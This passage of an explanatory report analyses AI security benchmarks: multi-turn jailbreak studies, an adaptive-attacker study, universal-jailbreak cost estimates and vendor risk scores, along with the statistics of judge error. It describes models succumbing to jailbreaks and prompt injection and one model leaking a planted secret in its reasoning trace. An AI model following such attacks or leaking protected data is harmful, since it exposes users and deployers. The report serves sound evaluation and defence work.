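| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

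The study describes the multi-turn rates as 2 to 10 times the single-turn rates, but its figures give ratios from 1.7 to 8.5. It attributes the difference to the models' inability to keep up their defences over a long dialogue. However, a long dialogue also gives the attacker more chances. The single-turn rates average 13.1 percent, and at that rate at least one of seven independent attempts would succeed 63 percent of the time, close to the multi-turn average of 64.2 percent.

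Extra chances don't explain every model's result. The same calculation predicts a multi-turn rate of 61 percent for Qwen3-32B, which had 86 percent, and 69 percent for Gemma, which had 26 percent. The two tests also used different requests, so the subject matter may explain part of any difference. Cisco could isolate the effect of conversation by sending the same requests with the same number of messages, once as separate prompts and once as a dialogue.

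Chang and colleagues credit Gemma's low multi-turn rate to Google's attention to safety. But Gemma-3-1B has a billion parameters, far fewer than any other model in the test, and may have been too weak to produce what the attacker wanted. Testing a larger Gemma model would help decide between these explanations.

The sample size is also unclear. The study reports 499 conversations "across all models", but 96 intents and five strategies make 480 combinations. None of the multi-turn rates corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 499. With about 500 conversations per model, the margin of error would be at most 4.4 percentage points. If the 499 were split among the eight models, each had about 62, and the margin could reach 12 points. Either way, Mistral did much worse than Gemma, but the order of GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-4 could be due to chance.

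It is also unclear how much of each result is due to the model's weights. The testers reached the models through "API endpoints or local inference setups", and the study doesn't specify which was used for each model. When announcing Cisco's later security leaderboard, Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley warned that some cloud providers apply filters that testers can't disable, so the measured behaviour may reflect both the model's own resistance and the provider's filters.

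Cisco acknowledges in its disclaimer for the 2025 study that the judge may have produced false positives and negatives, and that repeating the study might not give identical results. It also says the findings are meant to highlight the value of professional AI security products, which Cisco sells.

A later test, by Cisco in 2026, shows how much a repeat test can differ. Cisco tested four versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without added filters or system prompts.

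| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.24% | 61.22% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.17% | 79.59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.33% | 78.57% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.55% | 91.84% |

Both 2026 rates for gpt-oss-20b are about double the 2025 rates. The cause is probably a change in the prompts, the attacker, the judge, the settings or the host, because published weights don't change by themselves. The increase is also too large to be sampling error, since the margin on the earlier single-turn rate was only about 1.5 points. A reader who compared one model's 2025 rate with another's 2026 rate could easily mistake a change in the test for a difference between the models.

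The multi-turn rates all match whole numbers of successes out of 98 conversations (60, 78, 77 and 90), though Cisco doesn't state the total in its article. If that total is right, the margins of error are between 5 and 10 points. In that case, gpt-oss-120b's advantage would be real, but gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b would be indistinguishable.

The "safeguard" versions are meant to classify text against a written policy, and OpenAI's *gpt oss safeguard technical report* advises against using them as chat models. Cisco tested them as chat models anyway because anyone who downloads the weights can use them that way. The models' poor results are a warning against that use, but they are weak evidence of how well the models work as filters.

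Multi-turn attacks don't always succeed more often than single-turn attacks. In Conley and Chang's study of closed models, all three Amazon Nova models had lower success rates for multi-turn attacks than for single-turn attacks, with a difference of 34.74 percentage points for Nova Lite. In the same study, Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was 44.83 points lower with reasoning mode on than with it off. A test report that gives only the model's name and "multi-turn" omits the reasoning setting, which can affect the rate more than the choice between two models.

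### The Superagent study

Superagent's July 2026 study, which Ubicloud commissioned and published, tested the same models with fixed questions and then with an adaptive attacker. Superagent reached Claude Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's API, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 through their developers' services in China, and Nemotron 3 Ultra through Together AI in the United States. Its software forwarded requests without adding a system prompt, filter or sampling settings.

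The first stage used public benchmarks in five areas:

- For refusal of harmful requests, Superagent used 400 prompts from HarmBench and 60 from StrongREJECT.
- For jailbreaks, it used 200 ready-made attacks from JailbreakBench.
- For prompt injection, it used 510 cases from InjecAgent and 10 from AgentDojo.
- For data extraction, it used 500 attacks from TensorTrust and 25 prompts about personal data.
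- For factual grounding, it used 860 questions that test whether an answer stays faithful to a supplied document.

The standard score is an average over the five areas, excluding blocked prompts. Each model had one full run, so the study has no measure of how much the scores would vary on a repeat.

In the second stage, an AI agent running on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 devised about 12 attack ideas for each model in each area. It started from the model's weakest benchmark results and changed its approach when an attempt failed. A success counted only if it recurred on a second run, passed a review for false alarms, and was serious enough to report. The adaptive index is based on the share of ideas that did not lead to a confirmed success.

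| Model | Standard score | Adaptive index | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.95 | 90.0 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.77 | 58.1 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 93.55 | 50.2 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.90 | 35.3 | 40 of 63 |

Both scores run from 0 to 100, but the standard score mostly reflects single answers to fixed prompts, while an attack idea in the second stage could take several messages. Ubicloud warns readers not to average the two.

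Superagent also changed what it graded. Some services return a reasoning model's intermediate steps, called its trace, along with the answer. Superagent graded only the visible answer in the benchmarks, but in the adaptive stage it also counted forbidden content in the trace as a failure, even when the model refused in its visible answer. In one test, DeepSeek's visible answer was a harmless status message, but its trace contained a planted secret in full.

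The harm from such a leak depends on who can read the trace. The secret is exposed if the museum's assistant shows visitors its reasoning or passes it to another service, but the leak does little harm if the museum discards the trace unseen. In the DeepSeek test, the system prompt forbade disclosure only in the final answer, so the model arguably obeyed the literal rule. The museum should therefore write rules that cover every output, and it should filter the trace as well as the answer.

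The attacker and the grading changed together, so the fall from 93.77 to 58.1 for Kimi K2.6 can't be attributed to adaptive attacks alone. Superagent could separate the two causes by publishing how many of the 104 confirmed successes appeared only in a trace. The form of the trace may also matter, because a service that returns a short summary of the reasoning gives an attacker less to find than one that returns all of it, even if the model wrote the same reasoning.

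### What one success in twelve can show

Each area's adaptive result rests on a handful of attack ideas. Claude's jailbreak result, for example, was 1 success in 12. The usual margin-of-error formula works badly for such small numbers, so statisticians use an exact interval. They look for the true rates at which the observed result would only just be plausible:

$$1-(1-p_L)^{12} = 0.025 \qquad\qquad (1-p_U)^{12} + 12\,p_U(1-p_U)^{11} = 0.025$$

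The two equations give the limits of the 95 percent interval. The solution to the left-hand equation is the lower limit, about 0.2 percent, the success rate at which one or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The solution to the right-hand equation is the upper limit, about 38 percent, the rate at which one or no successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time.

Nemotron's jailbreak result of 2 in 12 has an interval of about 2 to 48 percent, so it can't be told apart from Claude's. DeepSeek's 9 in 12 has an interval of about 43 to 95 percent, which is clearly higher than Claude's. None of the 12 data-extraction attempts against Claude was a confirmed success, but the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent.

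The totals are more informative. Claude's 6 in 60 gives an interval of about 4 to 21 percent, and Kimi's 27 in 64 gives about 30 to 55 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Claude and the open-weight models. But these calculations treat the attack ideas as a random sample, and the agent chose them separately for each model. A different attacker might find more weaknesses in one model than in another.

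Like repeated attempts at one attack, several conversations about the same goal will often end the same way. With *m* conversations per goal and a correlation of *ρ* between their results, *n* conversations are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In a design like Cisco's, with 480 conversations, five per intent and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 160. The margin of error is then about 1.7 times as large as a simple calculation would give.

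### Do guardrails explain the gap?

Ubicloud believes guardrails explain Claude's better results. It cites Anthropic's report that filters on prompts and answers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent in Anthropic's own tests. Ubicloud thinks the open-weight models ran much closer to the bare weights.

This explanation conflicts with Superagent's counting rule, which gave no model credit for a provider's blocks in either stage. Anthropic's blocks could have raised Claude's index only if Superagent mistook them for refusals. Otherwise, guardrails could have helped only in some way other than blocking.

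The Claude transcript quoted in the study also suggests that the model itself, rather than a filter, resisted the attack. Asked to summarise a document containing hidden instructions, Claude wrote the summary and warned the user about the instructions. Its reasoning trace shows that it had noticed them and decided to ignore them. An ordinary filter would have stopped the request or replaced the answer. Ubicloud chose this single example for illustration, so it can't show whether the same is true of the other 59 attack ideas.

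The gap is also widest for the data-extraction attacks, where a filter for harmful content would seem least useful. These attacks produced 11 confirmed successes in 12 against DeepSeek and none against Claude. A filter trained to catch weapons instructions or similar material would be unlikely to flag a made-up access code.

Keeping a model's weights private isn't enough to make it resist attack, since there are universal jailbreaks against two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is consistent with guardrails varying in quality, and Timm and colleagues credit the most resistant models' results to more than a year of work on layered defences.

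DeepSeek's model already had the lowest standard score and failed 8 of the 10 AgentDojo cases, so its result can be explained without adaptive attacks. In its *Security Stress Test* of the same model, FAR.AI found that attackers could reuse one fixed piece of text across many harmful requests.

Guardrails probably account for some of Claude's advantage, but the study can't show how much. Ubicloud notes that Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards and is offered to vetted users. Running the same attacks on both would measure the effect of the guardrails directly. The study ends by recommending purpose-built guardrails and proposing to add them to open-weight models, so the people who conducted it have an interest in how much guardrails help.

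### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can make the same two kinds of error as a filter. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes it recognises, and its false-positive rate is the share of failures it counts as successes.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed. A judge with 90 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false-positive rate would correctly count 90 of the successes and mistakenly count 45 of the 900 failures as successes, giving a measured attack success rate of 13.5 percent. A stricter judge, with 75 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false-positive rate, would count 75 of the successes and 9 of the failures as successes, giving 8.4 percent. The first rate is about 60 percent higher, even though both judges scored the same answers.

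With a true rate *t*, sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, the reported rate *r* is

$$r = s\,t + f\,(1-t)$$

Collecting the terms in *t* gives *r* − *f* = *t*(*s* − *f*), and therefore

$$t = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

The corrected rate for the lenient judge is (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 10 percent. For the strict judge, it is (8.4 − 1) / (75 − 1), also 10 percent.

The correction is least reliable for the safest models. With a 5 percent false-positive rate, a model that never gave a forbidden answer would still get a reported rate of 5 percent. If the reported rate is 6 percent and the tester knows only that the false-positive rate is between 3 and 7 percent, the true rate could be anything from zero to about 3.4 percent.

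False positives also build up over repeated tries. If testers count a goal as achieved once the judge flags any answer, and the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of answers, independently each time, a perfectly safe model will have an attack success rate of 92 percent after fifty tries. A model that really fails 5 percent of the time would get the same rate from an accurate judge, so the final figure can't distinguish the two.

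### What humans need to label

To correct the attack success rate for the judge's errors, human labellers have to check random samples of both the answers the judge flagged and those it didn't. The samples should come from the test itself, since a judge's error rates can change with the model and the type of attack. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, and some answers need two labellers to show how often people disagree.

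In the example with the lenient judge, people might check all 135 flagged answers and confirm 90. They might then check 200 of the other 865 and find 2 missed successes, or 1 percent. That suggests about 9 missed successes among the 865, for a corrected rate of 9.9 percent. The exact interval for 2 in 200 runs from about 0.1 to 3.6 percent, so the true rate could be between 9.1 and 12.1 percent. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the answers the judge did not flag, which testers are most tempted to leave unchecked.

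A simpler correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm. In the example, this gives 13.5 percent × 90/135, or 9 percent. It removes the false alarms but leaves out the successes the judge missed. Chang and colleagues report no error rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge, so readers can't apply either correction to Cisco's 2025 results.

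### How often judges are wrong

In earlier measurements, the better judges came close to human agreement. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares six automated judges with three expert annotators, who agreed with one another 95 percent of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority verdict 88 percent of the time. A simple rule-based judge had a 23 percent false-positive rate, and a small classifier missed 74 percent of the jailbreaks.

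More recent work shows how far judges can disagree about the same text. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Yang Gao (2026) ran four judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. The last column, calculated from Gao's results, gives the attack success rate each judge would report for these answers.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Success rate on the same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
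| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The HarmBench classifier was trained for this task. The others are small general-purpose chat models given short instructions, and Gao acknowledges that different wording might have improved their performance. The results don't apply to the large models that many testers now use as judges, but they show why "judged by a language model" is too vague.

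They also show why a tester can't use a precision figure from another test. The classifier's results imply a false-positive rate of about 16 percent. If only 5 percent of attacks on some other model truly succeeded, a judge with the same error rates would flag 20 percent as successful, and only about a quarter of those would be real successes. Multiplying the 20 percent by the published precision of 83.5 percent would give about 17 percent, more than three times the true rate.

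Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, report worse results. They collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open-weight models under several kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four specialised judges did only slightly better than chance.

That finding is narrower than the title suggests. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out most plain refusals, which are the easiest cases to judge, so a judge that does badly on it could still be accurate over a whole test. But flagged answers determine the success rate, so errors among them matter a great deal. The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, but swaps their percentages. If the counts are right, people confirmed only 22 percent of the answers the initial judge had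 flagged.

Schwinn and colleagues also saw false positives build up in practice. In one comparison, an attack that samples up to 10,000 answers per request had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for precision. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

FAR.AI's judge has the opposite weakness of missing successful attacks. Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels for 600 answers and found 89.0 percent agreement. The judge wrongly flagged 8 of 354 failed attacks (2.3 percent) but missed 58 of 246 successful ones (23.6 percent). Its miss rate was 33 percent for biology and 11 percent for cyberattacks.

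The labelling method probably makes the judge look somewhat better than it was. FAR.AI's reviewers rechecked the 84 answers on which the judge and the original labeller disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and sided with the judge on 18, which raised agreement from 86 to 89 percent. They didn't recheck the answers on which both had agreed, so any shared mistakes remained.

The choice of sample matters more. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues picked roughly equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers. Of the 206 unflagged answers, 58 (28 percent) were real successes. If that share held in a test where the judge flagged only 20 percent of answers, the true success rate would be about 42 percent, and the judge would have missed more than half of the successes. The share would probably be lower for a model that resists most attacks. None of the 200 labelled answers from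 Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a real success, so they can't be used to estimate how often the judge misses successes on those models.

Missed successes can greatly lower the count of universal jailbreaks. With the judge's overall error rates, a method that worked on 80 percent of goals would appear to work on about 62 percent, below the 75 percent threshold. A method would have to work on about 98 percent of goals to reach the threshold on average. FAR.AI acknowledges that its testing may have found more jailbreaks than it counted. The counts of 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore probably too low.

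## How testing firms turn results into risk scores

A testing firm may mark thousands of answers and publish a single number. To produce that number, it chooses which harms to test, weights them by severity, rescales the result, averages it with other results and sometimes turns the average into a grade. Each step discards information that a buyer might need.

### From marked answers to a grade

Suppose a tester checks the museum's assistant for three failures, running 100 attacks for each. The assistant chats about football in 30 attacks, reveals the gift shop's discount rules in 10, and emails the visitor list to a stranger in 2.

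A risk score covers only the harms the tester chose to check for. A model might recite private text from its training data, for example, but if the tester doesn't check for this, the score will look the same as if the model never did it.

Football chat matters much less than a leaked visitor list, so the tester gives the three failures weights of 1, 3 and 10:

$$\frac{1\times 30 + 3\times 10 + 10\times 2}{100\times(1+3+10)} = \frac{80}{1400} = 5.7\%$$

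Without weights, the failure rate would be 42 in 300, or 14 percent. The weighted rate of 5.7 percent no longer shows how often the assistant failed or how badly. A second assistant that never discusses football or discounts but emails the visitor list in 8 of 100 attacks would also get 5.7 percent, and most museums would consider it far worse.

The tester then subtracts the result from 100, so that a higher number is better, and gets 94.3. On this scale, a one-point gain doesn't always remove the same share of failures. Going from 98 to 99 halves the failures, while going from 50 to 51 removes only one in fifty. The score also omits the number of attacks, so a reader can't calculate a margin of error.

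When two scores are averaged, a high one can offset a low one. An assistant that scores 94.3 for security and 70 for answering harmless questions averages about 82, the same as an assistant with those two scores swapped.

Finally, the tester may convert the number to a letter grade. RiskRubric, from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance (2026), combines six dimensions, including security, privacy and reputation, into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. If a B covered 80 to 89, the museum's 82 would get the same grade as an 89 and a better grade than a 79, although 82 is closer to 79.

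### Six scores

The scores buyers are most likely to see differ in almost every respect. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* contains 17 benchmarks, but the table covers only its indirect prompt injection result.

| Score | Quantity | Better when | Attack set | Endpoint | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5's CASI | Resistance to common injections and jailbreaks, 0 to 100 | High | A library that gains over 10,000 prompts a month | Not stated in F5's introduction to the score | Monthly |
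| F5's Agentic Resistance Score | Resistance to AI agents that attack in several steps, 0 to 100 | High | Chosen by the attacking agents | Not stated in F5's introduction to the score | Monthly |
| Scale AI's Average Risk Score | Average share of harmful content supplied, 0 to 100 | Low | Over 1,010 expert-written prompts, 500 of them public | Not stated on the leaderboard | No schedule stated |
| MLCommons' AILuminate | Violations relative to a reference system, in five grades | "Excellent" | Single English prompts on 12 hazards | In each entry's name, such as "API" | New versions |
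| FAR.AI's cost to jailbreak | Dollars needed to find one reusable jailbreak | High | 1,000 random combinations of 67 techniques | Closed models with their developers' safeguards | As new models appear |
| Gray Swan's prompt-injection rate | Chance of at least one success within 15 attacks | Low | Private items, with attacks drawn from public competitions | Not stated on the tracker's front page | As new models appear |

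F5 and Scale AI both use the abbreviation "ARS" for a score. A score of 90 is excellent at F5, but at Scale AI it would mean that the model supplied almost everything the attackers asked for. Ranking both firms' scores together from highest to lowest would put some of the worst models at the top.

### F5's two scores

F5 acquired the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) with the security company CalypsoAI, which had called it the CalypsoAI Security Index. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025) criticizes ordinary attack success rates for treating all attacks as equal. CASI is meant to distinguish simple attacks from complex ones and to find a model's "Defensive Breaking Point", the easiest route to a successful attack and the least computing power it requires.

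The comparison with locks is about the damage an attack does, while the breaking point is about the effort it takes. F5 doesn't publish a formula or weights for CASI, so readers can't tell whether a poor score reflects many easy attacks that succeeded or a few serious ones.

For the Agentic Resistance Score, AI agents attack the model in several steps and adapt as they go. They try to extract personal data, work out how the system is built, and make the model break explicit instructions. The score has three parts: the skill an attacker needs, how long the defences last, and how much the attacker learns from a failed attack. F5 doesn't publish how it weights the three parts either.

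In July 2026, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored 89.81 on agentic resistance but only 31 on CASI. F5 Labs explains that a model can withstand long agentic attacks while remaining vulnerable to common jailbreaks. The two tests have different goals, so a model that readily writes forbidden text might still not reveal personal data.

A small model may also score well on resistance because it can't complete some of the tasks an attacker wants from it. Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, came fifth on agentic resistance that month with a score of 91.04, although it averaged 16 percent on F5's performance benchmarks.

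But F5's definitions also make the gap harder to explain. If common jailbreaks work so well on the larger Qwen model, an attacker needs little skill, which should lower the agentic score too.

The results from earlier months in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) suggest that changes in the CASI test or the tested service caused most of the gap.

| Model and score | May | June | July | August |
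|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, agentic resistance | 89.49 | 89.96 | 89.81 | Not in top ten |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, CASI | 91.03 | 73.31 | 31 | Not in top ten |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, CASI | 92.37 | 77.58 | 81.13 | 93.18 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, CASI | 91.49 | 74.73 | 76.08 | 91.68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, CASI | 98.32 | 93.63 | 92.54 | 97.40 |

In May, the two scores for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B were less than 2 points apart. F5 measured the same two things in July, so the difference between what the scores measure can't by itself explain a 59-point gap.

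The June fall affected models from three developers, and the other three models in the table had mostly recovered by August. The developers are unlikely to have all weakened and then repaired their models on the same schedule, so F5 probably used harder attacks or a stricter judge in June and July. Its library is meant to change every month, which keeps the test current but means a score of 80 in one month may not be equivalent to 80 in another.

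The further fall to 31 in July is harder to explain because the larger Qwen model's score rose slightly that month. A new attack might have worked especially well on the 122B model, F5 might have reached the model through a different host, or the figure might be wrong. F5 could narrow down the cause by sending the May prompts to the July endpoint. If the model still scored about 91, the new prompts would be the cause.

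Some agentic scores have the opposite problem and hardly change. F5 (2026) says both leaderboards are updated monthly, yet Microsoft's Phi-4 scored exactly 87.34 on nine consecutive leaderboards, from October 2025 to June 2026. A test with adaptive agents would almost never give the same result to two decimal places nine times, so F5 evidently reused an old result. The CASI table for February 2026 also repeats April's figures exactly, apparently by mistake. It omits Claude Sonnet 4.5, although F5's commentary gives that model a February score of 98.06, which would have put it second.

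F5 also lists a "Risk-to-Performance Ratio" without giving its formula. Nearly all the published rows fit a simple one:

$$\text{RTP} = 0.6 \times \frac{\text{CASI}}{100} + 0.4 \times \frac{\text{performance}}{100}$$

For Claude Fable 5 in August, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.9801 + 0.4 × 0.599 = 0.83, which matches the published value. If the formula is right, the "ratio" is a weighted average of security and performance, so a model can make up for losing 10 points of security by gaining 15 points of performance, an exchange a bank might not accept.

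### FORTRESS counts harmful details

Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark has a more transparent score. Each adversarial prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions, written by experts, about whether the answer contains particular harmful information. Three language models answer every question, and the majority decides. The Average Risk Score is

$$\text{Average Risk Score} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

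where *n* is the number of prompts, *q<sub>i</sub>* is the number of questions about answer *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the number that received a majority "yes". An answer with three out of six therefore contributes 50, while a simple count of successful attacks would have to call it a success or a failure.

The formula gives every question about an answer the same weight, so a minor detail counts as much as a decisive one. A model that completely answers a fifth of the prompts and one that gives a fifth of the harmful content every time also both average 20, although only the first gives an attacker complete answers.

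The three judges, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also appear in the ranking. Their judging doesn't seem to have favoured their own results much. On Scale AI's leaderboard, where higher scores are worse, o3 scored 16.01, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38.01, and the two listed versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.89 and 61.68, among the worst results.

Scale AI reports over-blocking in a separate Over-Refusal Score, the percentage of 500 harmless prompts that a model refuses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an Average Risk Score of 12.96 but refused 21.07 percent of the harmless prompts. Claude 4 Opus, with its thinking mode on, had a higher risk score of 24.76 but refused only 1.89 percent. With both scores, a buyer can decide which kind of error matters more. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index combines the two into one number, which fixes how much each kind of error counts.

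Scale AI ranks the models by risk alone, so a model can rank higher by refusing everything. A model's rank also depends on which other models are in the table. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first in an older table with a score of 12.96, but the same score tied for third after Scale AI added more models.

The open-weight models' scores range from 20.61 for Llama 3.1 405B to 74.39 for DeepSeek R1. The leaderboard doesn't name the endpoints, so a host's filter may have lowered Llama's score. Llama's good score is therefore weaker evidence about the model's weights than DeepSeek R1's bad score.

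### AILuminate grades on a curve

MLCommons' AILuminate compares each system with two others. It takes the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and combines them into a reference system. The grade then depends on a ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{system's share of violating answers}}{\text{reference system's share of violating answers}}$$

A ratio above 3 is graded "Poor", one above 1.5 and up to 3 is "Fair", one from 0.5 to 1.5 is "Good", and one below 0.5 is "Very Good". Only the top grade, "Excellent", uses an absolute standard and requires fewer than 0.1 percent violating answers.

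Suppose the reference system violates the standard in 2 percent of its answers. A chatbot that does so in 2.5 percent has a ratio of 1.25 and is rated "Good". If better small models later reduce the reference rate to 1 percent, the same chatbot has a ratio of 2.5 and becomes "Fair". This is reasonable if the buyer wants to know how a system compares with the alternatives, but the museum can't work out from the rating how many bad answers to expect.

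Because the grades are wide, systems with the same grade can also differ greatly. Two systems graded "Good" could have ratios of 0.5 and 1.5, so one could produce three times as many violations as the other. MLCommons publishes a detailed report for each system, and a buyer choosing between two with the same grade should start with those reports.

AILuminate results show when the tested system includes a filter. MLCommons graded Mistral's open-weight Ministral 8B "Fair" for the plain API service and "Good" in a separate entry labelled "with output moderation". Buyers can't tell from the grades how much the filter helped, because each grade covers a range of ratios. The ratio might have fallen from 1.6 to 1.4 or from 2.9 to 0.6.

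The benchmark uses single prompts meant to resemble those of a naive or moderately knowledgeable user, so a good grade is weak evidence that a model can resist skilled attackers. MLCommons covers jailbreaks in a separate benchmark and released version 0.5 of it in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*.

### The price of a reusable jailbreak

FAR.AI measures a model's security by estimating how much an attacker who combined known techniques at random would spend before finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues put this cost at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

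In its simplest form, the calculation divides the cost of testing one candidate by the chance that it works:

$$\text{expected cost} = \frac{\text{cost per candidate}}{\text{share of candidates that are universal jailbreaks}}$$

For Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random candidates were universal, so an attacker would need to test about 16 on average to find one. The total cost of $58 works out to about $3.70 per candidate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 1,000 were universal, so an attacker would need about 56 tests on average, at $5 each. These unit costs are approximate because FAR.AI's full calculation also corrects for candidates that largely duplicate one another.

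None of the candidates worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI could calculate only a lower limit on the cost, which *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* gives as $14,200. With no successes in 1,000 tests, the true success rate could still be about 0.3 percent, or one candidate in 330. At $5 each, 330 tests would cost less than $1,700. The published limit is more than eight times as high, so it must also reflect a higher cost per candidate or another part of the calculation.

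The hundredfold gap may therefore partly reflect what the models cost to test. If the estimate includes the developer's charges, as seems likely, a developer could raise its model's score by raising its prices. The number of jailbreaks found doesn't have this problem, and it ranks the models in the same order.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, claims that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". The technical report supports a weaker claim, because it counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in at least one of the five areas, and most of the jailbreaks found at random worked in only one.

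A dollar figure is easy to understand and shows how much an attacker's effort matters, but it measures only the cost of the first discovery. Once someone publishes a working method, the next attacker pays almost nothing for it until the developer fixes the weakness. An adaptive attacker might also spend less. FAR.AI says its figures assume an attacker with its own tools and don't represent a market price.

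A buyer of an open-weight model can't use the ranking directly, because all four models in it are closed. FAR.AI could run the same search on a hosted open-weight model, but the resulting price would apply to that endpoint with its filters. The price for the downloaded weights could be much lower.

### Gray Swan's rate within a fixed number of attacks

Gray Swan gives attackers a fixed number of tries and reports how likely they are to succeed at least once. The number is 15 for indirect prompt injection, according to iAfrica's report on the tracker. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the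 tries as 15 different attacks, which is a harder test than sending one attack 15 times.

The number of tries strongly affects the score. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan benchmark in which attackers succeeded against that model 4.7 percent of the time with one try, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If every try had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38 and 99 percent, so some attacks or scenarios probably hardly ever work on the model.

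A rate for 15 tries therefore gives only a minimum for the average single-try rate:

$$p \ge 1-(1-R_{15})^{1/15}$$

*R*<sub>15</sub> is the chance of at least one success in 15 tries. The minimum is about 17 percent for Nemotron, 7 percent for Kimi and 0.16 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

The units differ even within Gray Swan's tracker. Its benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse report the chance of a break within one attempt. Its public competition in November 2026 reported a break rate per attempt, which was 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This is far below 94.3 percent, but at that rate up to 84 percent of attackers would succeed within 15 tries. The competition also used different attacks, so the remaining difference doesn't mean that either figure is wrong.

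Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It draws its attacks from competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Such attacks are more realistic than ones written by a committee, but they may work best on the models they were written against, which would favour models released later.

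The size of the current set is uncertain. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a secondary source, describes 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The tracker has since moved to version 2.0 of the benchmark, which may use a different set.

Gray Swan (2026) lets others reuse its public results and says it has a policy on conflicts of interest. It may need that policy for Nemotron. On 2 December, a day after the launch, the tracker added prompt-injection results for a version of the model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If that version includes Gray Swan's own protection, the company is scoring its own product on its own benchmark.

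### Reweighting DeepSeek's score

Superagent's study for Ubicloud gives enough detail for readers to rebuild its standard score and try other weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score is the plain average of its results in five areas:

$$\frac{84.42 + 93.50 + 59.02 + 62.20 + 95.35}{5} = 78.90$$

DeepSeek's third number, for prompt injection, is much lower than the other models' scores, which are all above 99. It averages the results of two benchmarks. DeepSeek passed 2 of 10 AgentDojo scenarios, or 20 percent, and about 500 of 510 InjecAgent cases, or 98.04 percent. Superagent weighted the benchmarks equally, so one AgentDojo scenario counts as much as 51 InjecAgent cases. Passing one more scenario would have raised DeepSeek's overall score by a full point.

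If Superagent had pooled all 520 cases instead, DeepSeek would have passed 502 of them:

$$\frac{2 + 500}{520} = 96.5\% \qquad\qquad \frac{84.42 + 93.50 + 96.5 + 62.20 + 95.35}{5} \approx 86.4$$

DeepSeek's overall score rises by 7.5 points, although none of its answers has changed. The gap between it and Claude Opus 4.8 falls from about 16 points to less than 9.

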